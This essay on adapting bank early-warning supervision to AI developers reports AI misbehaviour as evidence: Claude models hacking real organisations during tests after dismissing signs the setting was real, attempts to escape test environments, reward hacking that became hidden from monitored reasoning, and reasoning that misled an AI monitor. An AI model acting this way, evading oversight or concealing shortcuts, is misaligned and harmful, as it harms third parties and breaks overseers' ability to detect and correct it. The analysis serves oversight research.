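*Certified Safe* (2024) observes that developers are not very forthcoming about safety and favours approval regulation, which would require them to make the case for certifying a product. This gives developers a stronger reason to disclose. But approval works through checkpoints, and a supervisor would still need a way to follow what happens between them.

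The premise is false now. A legislature could make it true fairly quickly for things people can count, such as overdue security reviews, but much less easily for how capable or trustworthy a model is.

### An outcome to predict

SCOR predicts downgrades, which examiners record the same way for every bank. The obvious counterpart for AI developers is a serious incident, and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how well incidents might serve as outcome labels.

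Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three on 30 July. Claude models were attempting hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The number of events depends on who is counting and how:

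| What counts as one event | Number |
|---|---|
| The whole episode, as of September | 1 |
| Each incident known on 30 July | 3 |
| Each incident known after a wider search | 4 |
| Each incident, plus a similar one in a British government test | 5 |
| Each run of a test in Anthropic's four incidents | 7 |

The first row follows the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor that treats intrusions at three organisations as a single event. The British case is also hard to classify. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions. A supervisor would include this case when tracking how models behave, but not when tracking faulty test environments.

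Further searching also changed the count of incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests and missed a group of tests that also had internet access. It came across that group in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a break-in from January. For seven months, anyone compiling the data would have recorded no break-in for January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

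Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the situation was real and had acted recklessly. If the outcome being predicted were "harm caused by a misaligned model", the label for these incidents would have changed from 0 to 1 within a couple of months.

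The outcomes also depended partly on luck. One of the models, used only for internal research, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same transcript. A record of incidents would include only the original run, in which it stopped.

A narrower definition would deal with part of this. Supervisors could count each outside organisation whose systems a developer's model entered without permission, provided every developer searched its records the same way.

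A warning model for AI developers could also predict grades instead of incidents, as SCOR does for banks. An assessor with inside access would grade every developer on a fixed scale twice a year, and the model would predict falls in the grade. It would then be predicting an opinion, which involves some circularity, but bank supervisors have found such predictions useful. No assessor with inside access has yet issued such a set of grades.

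### Six events in five years

Whatever outcome the system was meant to predict, there would be very few cases of it. If ten developers reported every quarter for five years, and trouble followed 3 percent of the reports, there would be six cases in 200 reports. Three percent is close to the rate at which examiners downgraded banks in SCOR's tests from 1993 to 2002.

| | Ten AI developers over five years | SCOR's tests, 1986–2002 |
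|---|---|---|
| Observations | 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 | 126,505 |
| Events | 200 × 0.03 = 6 | 7,162 |
| Events for each of 12 ratios | 0.5 | 597 |

The comparison overstates SCOR's advantage slightly, because the FDIC fits each version to a single year of ratings, while the tests cover 17 years. But even the calm years after 1992 had about 200 downgrades each.

A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten events for every input in a model like a logit. By this rough standard, six events are too few for even one input. At this rate, ten events would take more than eight years to accumulate, and the 120 needed for 12 inputs would take a century.

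Six events are too few even to establish how common trouble is. The true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 percent. With 40 reports a year, about three years in ten would pass without an event.

The count of six may also overstate the amount of information. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests built by one outside company, so an analyst would learn about one supplier's mistake rather than four separate weaknesses. Mehta points out that developers share test suites, cloud providers and software tools, so a single fault could cause incidents at several of them in the same quarter.

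Supervisors could predict a more common outcome, as the Federal Reserve did when it moved from failures to downgrades. If they counted near misses, and these followed 30 percent of reports, there would be 60 events, perhaps enough for a model with six inputs. But developers would have to disclose their own near misses, and careful developers would report more of them.

Analysts could also study models instead of companies. A developer could use its millions of transcripts to work out which behaviour tends to come before a break-in. That would help the developer, but a supervisor could not tell from this whether the company was becoming less careful. The transcripts would all come from one company, just as a million loans can all come from one bank.

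This premise fails, but its failure matters less than it might seem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that few firms build frontier systems, so the state can keep track of them relatively easily without a massive increase in its capacity. Bank supervisors need SCOR because they cannot re-examine thousands of banks ahead of schedule. A supervisor with ten developers could review all ten every quarter and would need a formula much less to choose among them.

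### Whether the next problem will look like the last

Bank models stayed surprisingly accurate over time in Whalen's tests, at least while banks' trouble still came from unpaid loans. Anthropic's incidents also give this premise some support, because the company had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models and does not regard the break-ins as a new kind of failure.

Anthropic had not foreseen how severe they would be. Tests before release gave no warning. None had combined a task the model could not solve within the rules with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Anthropic has since recreated such situations and run several models through them. The table shows the results for four models, in order, beside a figure from each model's training.

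| Model | Severely harmful action in a recreated hacking exercise | Attempted to escape the test environment in other tasks | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 2.5% |

In the last column, "biased reasoning" means that a model's reasoning identified a rule and then justified breaking it. A developer could report this kind of figure every week during training. But Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the four models and was by far the most willing to do serious harm in the recreated exercise, so a supervisor who relied on the training figure would have been least concerned about it.

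Four models are too few to settle much, and Anthropic warns that the training tasks differed between them and that an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, I would not want to forecast the next model's behaviour from these numbers, because Mythos 5.1 is better than Opus 5 on one test but not on the other.

The speed of AI progress makes this worse. Mehta puts its cycle at weeks to quarters, compared with years for bank credit. By the time supervisors had seen ten events, most of them would concern models that nobody used any more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that models and users change together, so the signals from software that monitors models in use can degrade and trigger the wrong response.

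Company practices probably change more slowly than models do. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. This ordinary control failure could recur with any future model. Data on whether developers check such controls should therefore stay relevant longer than models' test scores, much as examiners' views of a bank's management seem to.

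### Figures that people and models can distort

Unlike a bank, which has to decide to falsify its Call Report, an AI developer can distort its figures without meaning to, because training changes the behaviour that the figures measure.

Google's October 2026 report, quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good mark without doing the task properly. Models' written reasoning often includes mentions of such shortcuts, which developers could easily count to monitor the problem. Google analysed a small training run in which a penalty had put pressure on the reasoning itself. Over the run, shortcut-related language became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent.

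The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who tracked only the language would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

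Models can also recognise tests. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. In real surroundings they might behave better, or they might reason their way to the false conclusion that a real target is fake, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident. The percentage in the table does not show which they would do.

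The same problem affects automatic monitoring. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself an AI model, would have caught the original Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50 percent. A low number of alerts may therefore mean either that little went wrong or that the model's reasoning misled the monitor.

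Developers also have an ordinary incentive to game their scores. Mehta considers this the scheme's most important structural weakness and compares it to banks choosing favourable assumptions when they calculate how risky their own assets are. The Basel rules responded with a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure. If a bank's own method gives $50 million of risk-weighted assets and the standard method gives $100 million, the bank must count at least $72.5 million. Mehta would likewise have developers publish both their own score and a standard one, and would give outsiders the right to audit the difference.

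That should work reasonably well when people exaggerate. It does little about a model that behaves differently when tested, because the standard method would use the same misleading results. More promising remedies are to have outsiders run tests the developer has never seen, keep the reported measures out of training, and rely where possible on figures no model can influence, such as how many environments an engineer has checked. Embedded evaluators could also correct developers' figures, as examiners correct Call Reports, if their terms of access included this.

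### Someone to act on a flag

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes monitoring as a way to detect and escalate risks more than a way to reduce them directly. At the FDIC, a flag goes to a named case manager with a deadline, but no one has that job for AI developers.

Several ways to fill the gap have already been proposed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested a supervisory authority that could fine developers, keep them out of the market or revoke their licences where licences were required, and noted that all of this depends on adequate information. *From Principles to Rules* suggested that it might even make sense to station some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Mehta proposes sending reports to groups of specialists who have agreed in advance how to respond to each kind of threat. In the United States, Mehta suggests, two existing federal bodies could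 share the work, but Mehta acknowledges that neither has a mandate to demand incident reports or enforce anything.

American politics may be shifting toward AI oversight. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on the body that oversees American brokerages. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

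Mehta takes seriously the danger that a public body with this power could use safety reports to spy on what developers can do, or to punish companies that had fallen out of favour. To reduce that danger, Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the data, collect as little of it as possible, and require periodic renewal of the scheme by the legislature.

A warning can be useful before any of this exists, as long as the response is modest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers publish their planned response to assessors' findings, report on progress, and set out where serious or unresolved concerns should go. Developers sometimes act without being compelled to. After the break-ins, Anthropic briefly halted some training, according to the OECD entry, and it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.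 But it did this after the harm had happened and become public, so the example doesn't show whether a company would do as much because a ratio had crossed a threshold.

Acting on a flag is also more urgent than in banking. A central bank can lend to a failing bank to stop a panic from spreading, but Mehta points out that nothing comparable exists for a dangerous model that has already spread.

### Screens that need no fitted model

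There are too few cases to fit a model, so a more modest proposal is to use screens and review any developer that crosses a threshold. A precisely defined outcome also matters less for screens, because a threshold only has to identify something worth asking about.

The developer, figures and thresholds in this example are invented. Each quarter, the developer gives an embedded evaluator three figures.

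| Screen | Flag if | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments whose isolation from the internet someone other than the builder has checked | Below 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Monitoring alerts that nobody has read after a week | Above 10% | **18%** | 6% |
| Serious rule-breaking in outsiders' unseen tests | Above 5% | 3% | 2% |

In the first quarter, the unread alerts produce a flag. The evaluator visits and learns that the developer has installed a more sensitive monitor, which tripled the number of alerts to 6,000 before anyone hired more staff to read them. Of the 1,080 overdue alerts, the evaluator reads a random 300 and finds nothing serious. The developer clears the rest within a month, also without finding anything. The flag was a false alarm, although the visit showed that the developer had been short of reviewers.

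In the second quarter, every figure improves and the warning system raises no flag. That same quarter, one of the developer's models breaks into a real company's network during a test. A contractor built the test, and the first screen covers only environments that the developer runs itself, so the 98 percent figure is accurate but excludes the environment used in that test.

The evaluator can add contractors' environments to the screen the next day, as quickly as Federal Reserve staff could list institutions' bond losses in June 2022. The drawback, also familiar, is that nobody had thought of contractors until one of them made a mistake.

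False alarms would be manageable. Three screens run quarterly on each of ten developers would produce 120 results a year. If one in ten is a false alarm and each review takes two people two weeks, false alarms would take up 48 person-weeks a year, about one full-time job. Unlike the FDIC, a supervisor of ten companies could set thresholds low and look into anything odd.

Supervisors would find it much harder to learn whether the screens worked. If there were six serious incidents in five years and the screens gave warning of three, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. For a long time, supervisors would have to judge the screens by what the reviews found. Evaluators could also help by writing down their expectations before seeing the figures.

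### How screens differ from developers' own thresholds

Several developers already use their own thresholds, but these mostly concern a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The developer runs "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which is meant to go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If the critical level were a score of 80 and scores had been rising by ten points between rounds, the alert would have to be set at about 70.

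This is effectively a screen, and a sensible one. But the same review gives the framework only half marks for tracking risk, because it follows little besides capabilities, and no marks for having people whose job is to challenge management's decisions about risk. A supervisor would also want screens for unread alerts and unchecked environments, since a capability threshold would not have revealed that a contractor had left a test connected to the internet. It would still want the thresholds to detect that a new model could help someone make a weapon, which those other screens would miss.

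Developers can also move their own thresholds. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3*, Google's Gemini 2.5 reached an alert threshold, and Google then recalibrated the test so that the next model did not set it off. That account relies partly on the Gemini 3 model's own reading of Google's documents. The change may well have been justified, since a test that goes off too easily is of little use, and the FDIC has raised SCOR's threshold more than once. But the FDIC was setting a threshold for banks it supervises, whereas Google was changing a test of its own model.

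A developer can also change what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Mehta notes that Anthropic's earlier safety policies included commitments to pause or halt, and that its 2026 rewrite replaced them with public roadmaps and risk reports. Mehta's design keeps capability thresholds but has developers declare them in advance. Recent averages of the scores would set the normal level of safeguards, and a model that crossed a declared threshold would face tighter controls at once. This would bind a developer only if someone else decided when the threshold could change.
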